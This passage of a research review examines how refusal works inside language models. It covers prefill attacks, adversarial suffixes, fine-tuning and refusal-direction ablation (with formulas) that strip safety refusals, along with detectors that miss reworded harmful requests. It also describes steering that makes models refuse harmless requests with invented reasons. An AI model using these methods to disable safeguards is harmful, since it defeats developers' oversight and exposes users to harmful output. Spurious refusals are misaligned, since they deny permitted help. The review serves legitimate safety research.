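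The protection is also narrower than the table suggests. Lyu and colleagues gave the same kind of training to Llama-2-7B-Chat and tested it with harmful text placed partway through a refusal. The model continued the harmful text in 18% to 34% of cases, depending on the text's length. That is far better than the 77% to 86% for a model trained only on ordinary refusals, but worse than the same model's results against harmful openings. Training with harmful text at random points in the reply lowered the rate to between 3% and 6%. The model seems to learn to recover at the positions where harmful text appeared in training.

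In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) found the same with longer prefills, up to thousands of tokens. After 500 harmful tokens, a version of Gemma 2 with recovery training refused 47% to 61% of requests, depending on the test set, while the original model refused almost none. Claude Sonnet 4, which the researchers regard as having strong deep training, refused less than 25% after only 100 tokens. Recovery training was also easy to undo. After fifty steps of fine-tuning on harmless instructions, the retrained Gemma's refusal rate with a 100-token prefill fell from 90% to 10%.

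Their own method requires no training. At intervals during a reply, a program copies the text so far, inserts the markers that normally open the assistant's turn, and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If those tokens contain a refusal, the program stops the original reply. Otherwise it discards the copy. With this method, Claude Sonnet 4 refused more than 95% of the time, even after 500 harmful tokens, and Gemma 2 refused 79% to 94% of the time. The method worked less well on models with weaker safety training, such as a small DeepSeek model. Yet in every model the researchers tried, including the DeepSeek model, a probe on the inserted markers could distinguish harmful from harmless replies almost perfectly.

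The experiment shows that the model can still recognize the harm and refuse after it has begun answering, since it does both once the inserted markers return it to the start of a turn. This doesn't prove that safety training acts beyond the first words of a reply, because the markers recreate the situation in which that training taught the model to refuse.

The order of training examples can also affect later tokens. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies without a separate reward model. They retrained three open models with eight or nine billion parameters to refuse again after others had removed their refusals. They sorted the pairs from easy to hard, according to whether the model's own answer was closer to the safe or the unsafe reply, and trained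 on them in three stages. After each stage, the newly trained model became the reference model. DPO penalises distance from the reference, so each update let the model move further from where it had started.

The researchers measured how far training had lowered the log-probability of each token in 200 unsafe replies. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, the average reduction was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with the staged version. Prefill attacks succeeded less often after staged DPO than after standard DPO on all three models, with the success rate falling from 60.0% to 23.5% on Qwen3-8B and from 41.6% to 29.1% on LLaMA-3-8B. If the logarithms are natural, even the reduction of 3.3 makes a typical token about 27 times less likely, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that training barely affects later tokens. DPO explicitly trains against unsafe replies, so it may affect their later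 tokens more than training on refusals alone does. But prefills still succeeded on 34% to 60% of requests after standard DPO, so making each harmful token less likely does not guarantee that the model will stop partway through a harmful reply.

### Models that reason before they reply

Many current models write out a chain of thought before they reply, so the first words the user sees are no longer the first words the model produces. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, investigated at what point refusal is determined in such models. They had four open models write five chains of thought for each of 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts, and then five replies from each chain. Replies to the same prompt varied considerably less when they followed the same chain, so the reasoning, and not only the prompt, influences whether the model refuses.

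The researchers then took 32 prompts on which different chains of thought led to different outcomes, cut the chains off after each sentence, and had the model finish each shortened chain ten times. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model trained to imitate the reasoning of a larger one, the first sentence often decided the result. Two first sentences with nearly the same meaning could have opposite effects. On a request about identity theft, the model refused every time when the first sentence described the question as something another person was asking, but almost always answered when it described the question as something the model itself was trying to work out. The same sentences had broadly similar effects on a second model trained to imitate the same larger model.

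OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B settled on refusing or complying more gradually over its chain of thought than the DeepSeek model did. OpenAI had trained GPT-OSS-20B to reason about its safety policies, whereas DeepSeek documented no safety training for its small distilled models. This could explain the difference, but the models also differ in size and in how they learned to reason. At least on these prompts, the DeepSeek model's refusal was still shallow, but it depended on the first words of the reasoning instead of the first words of the reply.

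In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) found a second weak point, at the end of the chain of thought. They trained a probe to predict refusal and applied it at every token. In models that did badly on safety tests, including two small DeepSeek models, the probe's score rose during the reasoning, stayed high, and then fell sharply at the markers that end it, just before the reply. In better-trained models, such as Qwen3-Thinking, the score dropped little or not at all. The researchers traced the drop to a small number of attention heads. Switching off the 3% that did most to lower the score brought the rate of harmful replies below 10%. The models also refused more often when the researchers cut their reasoning short.

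The probe used by Yin and colleagues may have learned to recognise harm, because its examples of refusal came from harmful requests and its examples of compliance came from ordinary conversations. It therefore doesn't quite support their conclusion that these models intend to refuse until the last moment. If the probe does measure harm, that would reconcile the two studies, which share a model. A measure of harm could stay high until the end even if the first sentence of the reasoning has often settled that the model will comply, whereas a true measure of readiness to refuse should not. In either case, something at the boundary affects the reply, since switching off the heads changed what the models did.

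Yin and colleagues repaired the two DeepSeek models by fine-tuning them on the 700 safety examples with the largest drop in score, out of a set of about 40,000. On one benchmark, harmful replies fell from about 32% to 5% in one model and 3% in the other, close to the results of training on the full set. The small number of examples needed suggests that the training connected abilities the models already had and did not have to teach them what harm is.

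Safety training can also work better when it acts on reasoning that comes before the reply. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model trained to assess a request, commit to a decision and only then reply. Training changed the model's predictions throughout the assessment, most of all near the decision, but changed them little afterwards. When the researchers overwrote the decision, the reply became safer or less safe to match. Prefilling the first few words of the reply no longer bypasses the decision, but whether the model refuses or complies still depends on a short piece of text that comes before the reply.

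### Late training and a model's aims

These results suggest that refusal is a behaviour added late, on top of existing abilities. Base models can continue a refusal before anyone trains them to refuse, and six update steps removed most of Llama-2's refusals. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) argues that safety training raises the probability of refusal patterns the model already has but doesn't remove its ability to produce harmful content. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) calls deeper alignment an open problem and moves part of safety training into pretraining.

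The token measurements can't establish that a model with shallow refusals is indifferent to harm, or that its real aims are those of the base model. Refusals and answers diverge in their first words, so a change in behaviour will show up there whatever causes it. Even a model that had acquired a lasting aim of preventing harm would differ from its base model mostly in the first few words, as long as nobody interfered with its reply.

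Interfering with a reply is more revealing. Most of these models carry on when they are halfway through a dangerous answer, whereas a model that aimed to prevent harm would be expected to notice and stop. This is evidence against a strong aim of preventing harm that operates throughout a reply. The models could still have an aim that affects only how they begin a reply, though that may not deserve to be called an aim. Recovering from a dangerous start doesn't prove much either. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2 to do this with 256 artificial examples, which more plausibly taught it a new habit than gave it a new concern for people's safety.

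Continuing from the prefill also doesn't mean that the model has acquired a harmful goal from it. A new goal should change the model's conduct on unrelated tasks, but none of these studies tested for that. Kwon did run one relevant comparison, using the same harmful requests with an equally agreeable prefill that introduced a poem. The model hardly ever refused, but none of its replies contained harmful instructions, compared with 47% under the usual prefill. If the model had been set on fulfilling the request, it could have returned to it after a line or two of the poem.

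## The refusal direction

When a model has learned to begin replies with a refusal, its activations at the end of a prompt must contain some signal that makes those first words likely. Arditi and colleagues found that in each of the 13 open chat models they studied, a single direction, called the refusal direction, captures enough of this signal to control whether the model refuses. Later studies found other directions that also control refusal, so finding one such direction is not enough to establish what refusal consists of inside a model.

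### Subtracting one average from another

Arditi and colleagues found the direction by a method called difference-in-means. They ran each model on 128 harmful instructions and 128 harmless ones, and recorded its activations at the markers between the end of the instruction and the start of the reply. For each marker and layer, they averaged the activations over each set and subtracted one average from the other:

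r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

Averaging cancels most of what is specific to individual prompts and keeps what the harmful prompts share and the harmless ones lack. The length of r is the distance between the two averages.

Each combination of marker and layer gives its own r. Llama-3 8B has 32 layers and five markers, which makes 160 candidates. The researchers tested the candidates on separate instructions and kept the one that best prevented refusals when removed. To qualify, a candidate also had to cause refusals when added, and removing it had to leave the model's predictions for harmless requests almost unchanged. They excluded candidates from the last fifth of the layers because a direction found that late might only represent a word such as "I". Removing it would then stop the model from writing that word without changing what led it to refuse.

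They removed a direction by directional ablation, where r̂ is r scaled to length one:

x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

Real activations have thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose that harmful requests average (4, 5) and harmless ones (1, 1). Then r = (3, 4), which has length 5, so r̂ = (0.6, 0.8). For a harmful request with activation (5, 5), the amount along r̂ is 5 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 7, and ablation gives

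x′ = (5, 5) − 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6)

This point is perpendicular to r̂, because 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. It is the original activation's perpendicular component, so the activation has lost only the part along r̂.

Applying the same formula to the two averages gives (0.16, −0.12) for both, because they differed only along r. Individual harmful requests may still differ from harmless ones in other ways. Adding r instead moves a typical harmless request to where a typical harmful one lies, since (1, 1) + (3, 4) = (4, 5).

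Arditi and colleagues ablated the direction at every layer and every token, so that no later layer could write it back. They added it only at the layer it came from. They also tried subtracting r, which prevented refusals about as well as ablation did. But subtraction also moves harmless requests. In the example, it moves them from (1, 1) to (−2, −3), where no ordinary request lies. Llama-3 8B's prediction loss on harmless text of the kind it normally writes rose from 0.195 to 0.441 after subtraction, but only to 0.213 after ablation.

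### What removal and addition do

The 13 models came from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families and had between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. Without any intervention, they refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. In Llama-3 8B, ablation cut the share of replies containing a stock refusal phrase, such as "I cannot", from 95% to 1%. A reply without those phrases can still be harmless. For example, a Gemma model that had lost its refusals listed baking soda, citric acid and Epsom salt when asked for a bomb. A second model therefore judged the content of each reply, and the share it rated safe fell from 97% to 15% for Llama-3 8B.

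Adding r made the models refuse harmless instructions, and some refusals included invented reasons. When asked for three physical benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B declined on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

After ablation, Llama-3 8B could still write out a complete refusal sentence when a user asked it to repeat one, so the edit did more than block certain words. The researchers also showed that an equivalent change to a model's weights makes the effect permanent.

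Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, offers a reason why removing the refusal direction can leave so much else intact. In the 7-billion-parameter chat model OLMo-3, the direction lies in a part of activation space where activations hardly vary from one text to another. It carries little other information, so little else is lost when it is removed.

Removing the direction worked less well on Llama-2 when the model had its default system prompt. A system prompt is a block of standing instructions that developers often place before the user's first message, and Llama-2's tells the model to avoid harmful content. On 159 harmful requests, an edited Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers 79.9% of the time without that prompt and 22.6% of the time with it. For Llama-2 70B, the figures were 62.9% and 4.4%. Arditi and colleagues also gave Llama-2's system prompt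 to edited Qwen models, which kept answering, and they suggest that the two families respond differently to system prompts in general. Because an explicit instruction still prevented most harmful answers from the edited Llama-2 models, the results suggest that these models could decline requests without relying on the direction.

The "refusal direction" is named for its effect when someone manipulates it. The prompts used to find r were both harmful and likely to be refused, so r could equally represent harm or danger, as Arditi and colleagues acknowledge.

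### Whether safety training creates the direction

To find out where the refusal direction comes from, Arditi and colleagues looked for it in base models, which have had no safety training. They took the direction from four chat models and measured how strongly activations in the corresponding base models pointed along it. The activations did so for harmful instructions but not for harmless ones, much as in the chat models. The researchers concluded that the representation already exists after pretraining and that safety training reuses it to produce refusals.

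Two studies of OLMo, a model family with published checkpoints from successive stages of training, make this less certain. Reblitz-Richardson computed a difference-in-means direction in the OLMo-3 base model and compared it with the direction in the finished chat model. The cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.155. Two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.012. A stricter baseline, which allows for activations varying much more along some directions than others, gave values below 0.070 in 95% of cases. The base model therefore had a weak precursor of the refusal direction. This precursor came no closer to the final direction over 13 checkpoints late in pretraining, where the cosine stayed between 0.139 and 0.155.

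*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) studied a smaller model, OLMo-2 1B. The base version rarely refused, and ablating a direction computed from it made almost no difference. After supervised fine-tuning, the model refused nearly all the harmful prompts in the test, and ablation had a clear effect, which was larger after later stages of training.

The findings conflict less than they appear to. A cosine of 0.155 means that the base model's averages for harmful and harmless prompts differ along the chat model's direction by 15.5% of the total distance between them. Harmful prompts will therefore score higher along it on average, as Arditi and colleagues observed, even though most of the difference lies in other directions. But they found the direction about as strongly expressed in base models as in chat models, which is stronger than expected from such a low cosine.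 Safety training may reuse more of what the base model already represents in some model families than in others. Arditi and colleagues also measured the signal in base models without changing it, so their result doesn't show that it has any effect there.

### Why refusal might gather in one direction

Labunets traces the concentration of refusal in one direction to the repetitive openings of the refusals in training data. When a developer trains a model to begin a reply with token t, lowering the loss calls for moving the last layer's activation in proportion to

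w(t) − Σ p(k) w(k)

where w(k) is the stored vector that the model compares with the activation to score token k, p(k) is the probability it currently gives that token, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If every refusal in the data starts with "I", then w(t) is the same for a question about burglary and a question about poisons. Both activations move in roughly the same direction, provided the second term doesn't differ too much between them. If refusals start in many different ways, the movements spread out.

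Labunets measures the spread with stable rank, which is 1 when all the movements lie along one line and rises as they spread over more directions. For the targets of training on the first token, stable rank equals 1 divided by the share of refusals that begin with the most common token. It is 1 if all the refusals begin with "I", and 4 if they are split equally among four first tokens. For the actual differences between harmful and harmless prompts in OLMo-2 1B, the stable rank was between about 1 and 3, although the 60 examples could have spread over more dimensions.

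Labunets then trained copies of the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using refusals with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different first tokens. Labunets compared the copies when each first refused at least 60% of the time. In copies trained with more varied first tokens, the stable rank was higher and ablating a single direction reduced refusals less.

This experiment was small and used a small model, and varied openings would probably not be a complete defence by themselves, as Labunets says. But it suggests that the single direction is partly a by-product of how developers write training data. Language models may be able to store refusal in other ways, and a direction that formed because thousands of examples began with the same word needn't correspond to one concept.

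### An adversarial suffix and the refusal signal

Removing a direction requires access to a model's activations or weights, whereas a jailbreak changes only the prompt. Arditi and colleagues examined whether an adversarial suffix, an optimised string placed after the request, has a similar effect. From 100 such strings, they picked one that worked on a wide range of requests to Qwen 1.8B Chat.

Researchers ran the model on 128 harmful instructions under three conditions: as written, with an adversarial suffix, and with a random string of the same length. At the last token before the reply, the signal along the refusal direction was strong for the plain instructions and for those with random strings. With the adversarial suffix, it fell to about the level seen for harmless instructions.

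To find where the signal was lost, the researchers then identified the eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction on harmful instructions. These heads normally attended to the instruction, but when the adversarial suffix was added, their attention shifted to the suffix and their contribution along the refusal direction dropped sharply. Random strings did not have this effect.

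Like a prefill, the suffix comes after the request, so it can't have changed the activations at the request itself. Any information about harm in those activations was still available, but the heads that would have carried it forward were attending to other tokens. The suffix therefore seems to have interfered with refusal more than with recognition of harm. This is not conclusive, because the model could also recognise harm partly at later tokens, which the suffix did influence.

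The analysis covers one suffix on one model with 1.8 billion parameters. Arditi and colleagues say they had trouble finding suffixes that worked across prompts and models. They saw the signal fall but did not restore it to see whether the refusals returned. The experiment therefore shows that the suffix suppressed the signal, but not that this was the only reason it worked.

### Other directions that control refusal

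Arditi and colleagues' two interventions show that one direction is enough to control refusal. Refusal may still involve more than one direction, since other directions might pass the same tests and r might combine several signals that usually occur together.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for other directions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. They did not subtract averages. They started from random vectors and had a computer adjust them until adding a vector caused refusals and ablating it prevented them, with as little change as possible to replies on harmless requests. They then looked for whole regions in which every direction had these properties. The regions have the form

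λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ ≥ 0

where the vectors b are perpendicular to one another. With two such vectors, the region is the quarter of a plane that lies between them. The researchers call it a concept cone. Negative values of λ are excluded because they would push against refusal.

They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested. They checked each cone by sampling 256 directions from it and ablating them one at a time. In cones with more dimensions, ablating the least effective directions prevented fewer refusals, especially in the smaller Qwen models, so it is only loosely true that every direction in a large cone controls refusal. Larger models supported larger cones, possibly because their activations have more dimensions. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's activations have 5,120, compared with 1,536 for the 1.5-billion-parameter version.

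Several perpendicular directions need not mean several mechanisms. If r and v are perpendicular, ablating v leaves the amount along r unchanged at that layer:

r · (x − (v · x) v) = r · x

for v of length one. But the next layer computes its output from the whole activation, including the part that has just changed. When Wollschläger and colleagues ablated one of two perpendicular refusal directions, the signal along the other also shrank in later layers. Ablating either might therefore interrupt the same chain of computation at a different point.

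They responded with a stricter criterion, representational independence. Two directions are representationally independent if ablating either one doesn't change, at any layer, how strongly the activations point along the other. They found several refusal directions that were independent, or nearly independent, of the difference-in-means direction and of one another. Each new direction was less effective than those before it, but all worked much better than random vectors. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of them together prevented more refusals, and ablating four prevented more than ablating the difference-in-means direction. Combining difference-in-means directions from several layers didn't produce a similar improvement.

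This kind of search can find directions that control refusal when manipulated but play no part in the model's normal operation. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore tested whether a prompt could affect one of them. They searched for adversarial suffixes that both made the model answer and weakened the signal along an independent direction. The suffixes they found did weaken the signal, and they succeeded on 36% of harmful requests, about as often as ablating that direction did. A study that tracks only r could therefore miss part of what a jailbreak does to refusal.

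The evidence for wholly separate mechanisms is weaker than the evidence for several directions. The researchers acknowledge that they optimised all their directions on the same target replies. They produced those replies by adding or ablating the difference-in-means direction, which may have led the search to find variants of the same behaviour.

Some newer models seem to depend less on any one direction. Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, found that ablating one direction prevented most refusals in the smallest Qwen3 model but few in the versions with 8 and 14 billion parameters. Reblitz-Richardson's attempt to remove refusal from GPT-OSS-20B with a single direction reversed only 4% of held-out refusals. Arditi and colleagues' method worked on a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters, so size alone can't explain these results. Both Qwen3 and GPT-OSS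 reason in writing before they reply. If a model decides gradually, as it reasons, whether to refuse, as Yamaguchi and colleagues found for GPT-OSS-20B, a direction measured at the end of the prompt may capture only part of the process.

Winninger's result also shows that the tests for a refusal direction can give conflicting results. Removing further directions from the 8-billion-parameter model prevented more refusals, but adding most of those directions one at a time did not clearly cause refusals. Winninger doesn't know whether the conflict comes from the structure of refusal or a mistake in the implementation.

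### Refusals of different kinds

Models can also refuse requests for reasons other than harm, such as when a question is too vague, requires abilities they lack, or assumes they have a body. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) used three chat models with seven to nine billion parameters to compute a separate difference-in-means direction for each of 11 categories of refusal. The categories included help with crime, hate speech, unqualified professional advice, incomplete questions, and harmless requests that sound dangerous.

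The 11 directions were clearly different. The cosine between two of them was typically 0.4 to 0.6, an angle of roughly 53 to 66 degrees, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular. Directions for safety refusals were closer to one another than to those for vague or impossible requests.

Adding these directions nevertheless had almost the same effect. On a test set of 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, the direction for questions that treat the model as human made Gemma 2 9B refuse all the harmful prompts and 97% of the harmless ones. Directions for crime and hate speech made it refuse every prompt. The choice of direction mainly affected the wording. The direction for questions that treat the model as human made it stress that it was not a person, while the direction for incomplete questions made it give short expressions of confusion. Part of the similarity comes from the strength of the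 intervention, since refusal rates can hardly differ when the model refuses nearly everything.

Ablation distinguished the directions much better. Joad and colleagues took prompts that a model had refused, across all 11 categories, and counted how many it no longer refused after ablation. They also tested a mixed direction, computed from prompts drawn from each category in turn.

| Direction removed | Qwen 7B | Llama-3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
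|---|---|---|---|
| Median of the 11 categories | 6.5% | 19.5% | 1.3% |
| Most effective single category | 73.5% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
| Mixed direction | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

The mixed direction is a single direction, yet it removed most refusals of every kind. A simplified model shows how this can happen. In the model, each category's direction is the sum of a shared part s and its own part u, and all these parts have equal length and lie at right angles. The cosine between any two categories is then 0.5, in the middle of the range that Joad and colleagues measured. Adding any one direction pushes the activation along s, which would explain why they all cause refusal. But ablating one direction removes only half of a signal along s, because the direction also points partly along u. Averaging all 11 directions keeps s and shrinks the separate parts, so ablating the average removes eleven-twelfths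 of the signal along s.

Real activations are less neatly organized, and the paper's two ablation tests are hard to reconcile. In one, removing the direction for general safety refusals suppressed most refusals of harmful requests, but the models still refused about 30% to 50% of vague or impossible requests. In the pooled test above, removing the same direction reversed only 1.8% of refusals in Gemma and about 14% in Llama.

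Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find more direct evidence of a shared part. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Many features correspond to something a person can name, such as legal language or threats of violence. In Gemma and Llama, a small group of features was active in every category of refusal, and a larger group was active in only one or a few. The shared features concerned things like illicit content and harmful requests, while the rarer ones often matched a particular style, such as legal disclaimers. Directions built from ten of these features made the models refuse, as the original directions had.

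### Features that stay dormant

The shared features may not all affect the outcome. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) broke the refusal direction of a small chat model into features and found one, associated with apologies, that was active in 97% of refusals. Strengthening it never made the model apologise. Another feature made the model more likely to begin its reply with the word "As", in English or Chinese, and the study attributes the direction's causal effect to this feature alone. That would fit Labunets' account, in which the direction develops from training on opening words. However, the researchers tested only that feature causally. Their dictionary of features also came from the base version of the model and accounted for only half the variation in the activations, so it may have missed or split other features that matter.

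In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) looked for features that refusals depend on in Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. For each of 861 harmful prompts, they started with features that pointed in nearly the same direction as r and discarded those with little effect on the probability that the reply would begin with "I". This left 2,538 features in Gemma and 110 in Llama. Switching off the relevant ones produced harmful answers to about 33% of prompts in Gemma and 70% in Llama. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen active features produced five harmful answers in Gemma and none in Llama.

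Many of the features that seemed to matter, 1,656 in Gemma and 77 in Llama, were not active on the prompts in question. When the researchers left these features out of the intervention, the number of prompts that got a harmful answer fell from about 600 to 372 in Llama and from about 280 to 103 in Gemma, even though switching off an inactive feature should make no difference. They infer that the inactive features are backups that become active when others are switched off and restore the refusal. When they switched off only the active features in Llama, 74% of the inactive ones became active at tokens from the chat format rather than the user's text.

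To test the backups, Prakash and colleagues artificially activated them while the models answered harmless questions. At moderate strength, Gemma described meditation as potentially harmful, and at higher strength it refused to discuss it. Llama only became incoherent, repeating the word "no" in its replies. It is also uncertain what the individual features are. Many that the search selected seemed to concern punctuation or programming, and training a sparse autoencoder twice on the same data may produce two sets of features that share only about 30% of their members.

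Backups are consistent with the finding that ablating one direction is enough to stop refusals. Arditi and colleagues ablated r at every layer and token, which would also remove anything a dormant feature wrote along r once it became active. Such a feature could restore the refusal only by working through another direction. A single direction can therefore control refusals that depend on many features, as long as those features act mostly through it.

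If a model still refuses through another mechanism when one is blocked, that is weak evidence that it pursues refusal as a goal. Prakash and colleagues describe such redundancy as widespread in language models, with several overlapping features often serving the same function, so we would expect backups for refusal even if it were only a habit.

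## Recognising harm and refusing are separate signals

The direction Arditi and colleagues found might represent harm as well as refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated the two by reading activations at two token positions. They found that chat models encode harmfulness mainly at the last token of the user's request, and refusal mainly at the last template token before the reply.

Both positions come after the whole request, so a model could encode either property at either one. The researchers compared the positions because they had noticed that models refused far fewer harmful requests when the template markers were missing. They took this as a hint that refusal forms at the markers.

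### Requests that break the pattern

Most requests can't show which property an activation reflects, because models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones. Zhao and colleagues therefore sorted plainly worded requests into four groups, by whether the request was harmful and whether the model refused it. The refused harmful requests and the answered harmless ones gave them two reference averages, μ₁ and μ₂. For any other request, with activation h, they could then compute

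s = cos(h, μ₁) − cos(h, μ₂)

which is positive when the activation lies nearer to the refused harmful requests. They applied this to the two groups of misfits.

| Misfit | Nearer group at the end of the request | Nearer group just before the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but answered | Refused harmful | Answered harmless |
| Harmless but refused | Answered harmless | Refused harmful |

The models answered some harmful requests and refused some harmless ones. At the last token of the request, the models' internal states for both kinds resembled those for other requests of the same harmfulness. Just before the reply, they resembled those for requests that the model had treated the same way. The researchers also checked neighbouring tokens, but the last token of the request was the only one where both kinds were grouped by harmfulness in every model.

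Zhao and colleagues point out that the second column could also mean that the activations before the reply still track harmfulness, and that the model answered some harmful requests because it had by then misjudged them as harmless. Clustering can't rule this out.

Their method of labelling the misfits also has a problem. According to *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026), the labels for the first position came from runs without the template markers. When Mishra and colleagues repeated those runs, the models mostly became incoherent and did not comply any more often. In Llama-3-8B, the group of harmful requests counted as answered grew from 39 to 226, but the share that the model had actually complied with fell from 88% to 10%. Many of these requests were probably ones the model would normally refuse, which would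 explain why they resembled refused requests. The result also weakens the observation that first drew attention to the markers.

Mishra and colleagues then tested the claim on 15 open models with the template in place. They used prompts that some models refused and others answered. For two models A and B, let π(A) be the chance that A's harm score is higher for a prompt A refused than for one A answered, counting only prompts on which the models disagreed. With π(B) defined in the same way, the test statistic is

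Π = π(A) + π(B) − 1

If both scores reflect only how harmful a prompt looks, they rank the prompts identically. B refused exactly the prompts that A answered, so if that ranking places A's refusals above A's answers 70% of the time, it places B's refusals above B's answers 30% of the time, and Π is zero. A positive Π means that each model's score tracks that model's own decisions.

The median was 0.04 at the end of the request and 0.23 at the last marker. The probability that a model's reply would open with a typical refusal word, a fairly direct measure of its decision, gave 0.45. The difference between the positions therefore remains with better labels and in many more models. At the last marker, the score began to follow the model's decision only about halfway through the layers.

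### How far apart the two directions are

Zhao and colleagues computed the harmfulness direction by difference-in-means at the end of the request. In Llama 2, its cosine with the refusal direction was about 0.1, so the two were nearly perpendicular. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports a similar result in a multilingual model, where the change in activations that accompanied a refusal had a cosine of at most 0.10 with the harm direction at every layer.

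Other measurements differ. *HARC* found that in Llama-3.1-8B the two directions were closely aligned around layer 12 of 32 and separated only in later layers. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) found them highly aligned wherever the researchers could estimate both, with cosines at 76% to 97% of the ceiling. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026), which studied longer conversations, calls the two representations "partially distinct", which is probably the safest summary of the geometry.

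Wollschläger and colleagues showed that perpendicular directions can still affect each other, so a small cosine between the harmfulness and refusal directions would not be enough to show that the two signals are separate. Because adding either direction makes models refuse harmless requests, Zhao and colleagues needed a task in which recognising harm and refusing would lead to different words.

### Asking the model whether a request is harmful

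In the reply-inversion task, the prompt describes a user's request and asks whether it could cause harm. The model has to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. This reverses the usual link between harm and the tone of the reply, since the model now has to respond to a harmful request with an agreeable word. The table shows the typical answers for two requests.

| Request | No steering | Steering with the harmfulness direction | Adding the refusal direction |
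|---|---|---|---|
| Making a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Making a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

Adding the harmfulness direction made a model refuse an ordinary request for a cake recipe, but changed its answer from "No" to "Certainly" when it was asked whether the cake could cause harm. Pushing the model towards negative or apologetic words would not have changed the "No", and pushing it towards agreeable words would not have caused the refusal. Both results make sense if the direction makes the model represent the request as more harmful, and the rest of the computation uses that representation to produce a reply that suits the task.

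Changing the signal changed the answer, which is stronger evidence than a probe could give. The reversal between the two tasks also narrows down what the signal contributes, but it doesn't show that the direction represents only harm. A signal for alarming or dangerous-sounding content would probably produce the same answers.

The evidence about the refusal direction is weaker. Zhao and colleagues conclude that it triggers refusal without reversing the model's judgement of harm, because the answer about the cake mostly stayed at "No". But pushing the model towards refusal would also make "No" more likely. In the bomb example, the same push changed a correct "Certainly" to "No". The push seems unlikely to have made a bomb look harmless to the model, so it probably acted on the choice of word. If so, we can't tell much from the answer about the cake about whether the model's judgement of harm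 changed.

A reader of the researchers' forum post raised the related point that answering "No" to a question is not the same as declining to answer it. Zhao and colleagues replied that "refusal direction" is mainly a functional name and that the direction may work by eliciting words associated with refusal. They expected that, without the instruction to choose between two words, the model would sometimes decline and sometimes give an answer close to "No". Their reply fits Labunets' account, which traces the direction to the repetitive openings of refusals.

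### After training to accept harmful requests

If harm recognition and refusal are separate, training should be able to remove one and leave the other. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests and found that this barely changed the harm signal. The models now answered such requests, but their activations at the end of each request still represented the request as harmful.

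Reblitz-Richardson obtained a similar result by ablation. Removing the refusal direction from OLMo-3 cut its refusal rate from 25% to zero on the prompts tested, while its score on moral judgements barely changed (0.73 against 0.75). The representations behind those judgements had largely formed during pretraining. After 1,000 training steps, a direction computed from moral and neutral texts already had a cosine similarity of 0.869 with its form at the end of pretraining. Later fine-tuning rotated the direction by about 40 degrees, after which it did not change further.

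So training or editing can stop a model from refusing without making it worse at recognising harm. The change must come somewhere after recognition, but it could be to a habit of refusing or to an aim of preventing harm, since both would come after recognition.

### A detector built on the harm signal

Zhao and colleagues turned the signal into a detector called Latent Guard. It computes the score s at the end of the request, averages it over all the layers, and flags the request if the result is zero or more. It flagged 75% of the harmful requests to Qwen2 that were wrapped in persuasive arguments. Llama Guard 3, a separate model that Meta trained to classify unsafe content, flagged 17.8%.

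These figures depend heavily on each detector's threshold. Mishra and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3 still ranked persuasively worded harmful requests above harmless ones nearly as well as it ranked the plain versions. But most of its scores for the persuasive versions had dropped below its threshold, so it flagged only 11% of the persuasive versions of requests it had flagged in plain form. A detector can also catch more harmful prompts by flagging more prompts of every kind, so they set each one to flag as many harmless prompts as the model itself refused. The test prompts were existing requests, reworded so that harmful ones looked more innocent and harmless ones more alarming.

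| Detector | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|
| Latent Guard, end of the request | 23% |
| The model's own refusals | 32% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 40% |
| Latent Guard moved to the last marker | 44% |

Llama Guard 3 did better than the original Latent Guard on every model compared, including on persuasion, but the comparison did not include Qwen2. Moving Latent Guard to the last marker helped, but there it mostly measured whether the model was about to refuse. Part of its advantage came from replies that the researchers' list of refusal phrases missed. In a sample of 135 replies to harmful prompts, all counted as answers under that list, only 13 gave harmful help.

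Most of the harm information these methods extracted from the model's activations was also available from the prompts' wording. A classifier that only counted words and word pairs ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones 75% of the time, compared with 65% for Latent Guard trained on the same 4,000 examples. A linear probe on the activations reached 81%, about the same as classifiers that used a general-purpose numerical summary of each prompt's text. The clearest exception was persuasion, where the probe beat the comparable text classifier in all 15 models.

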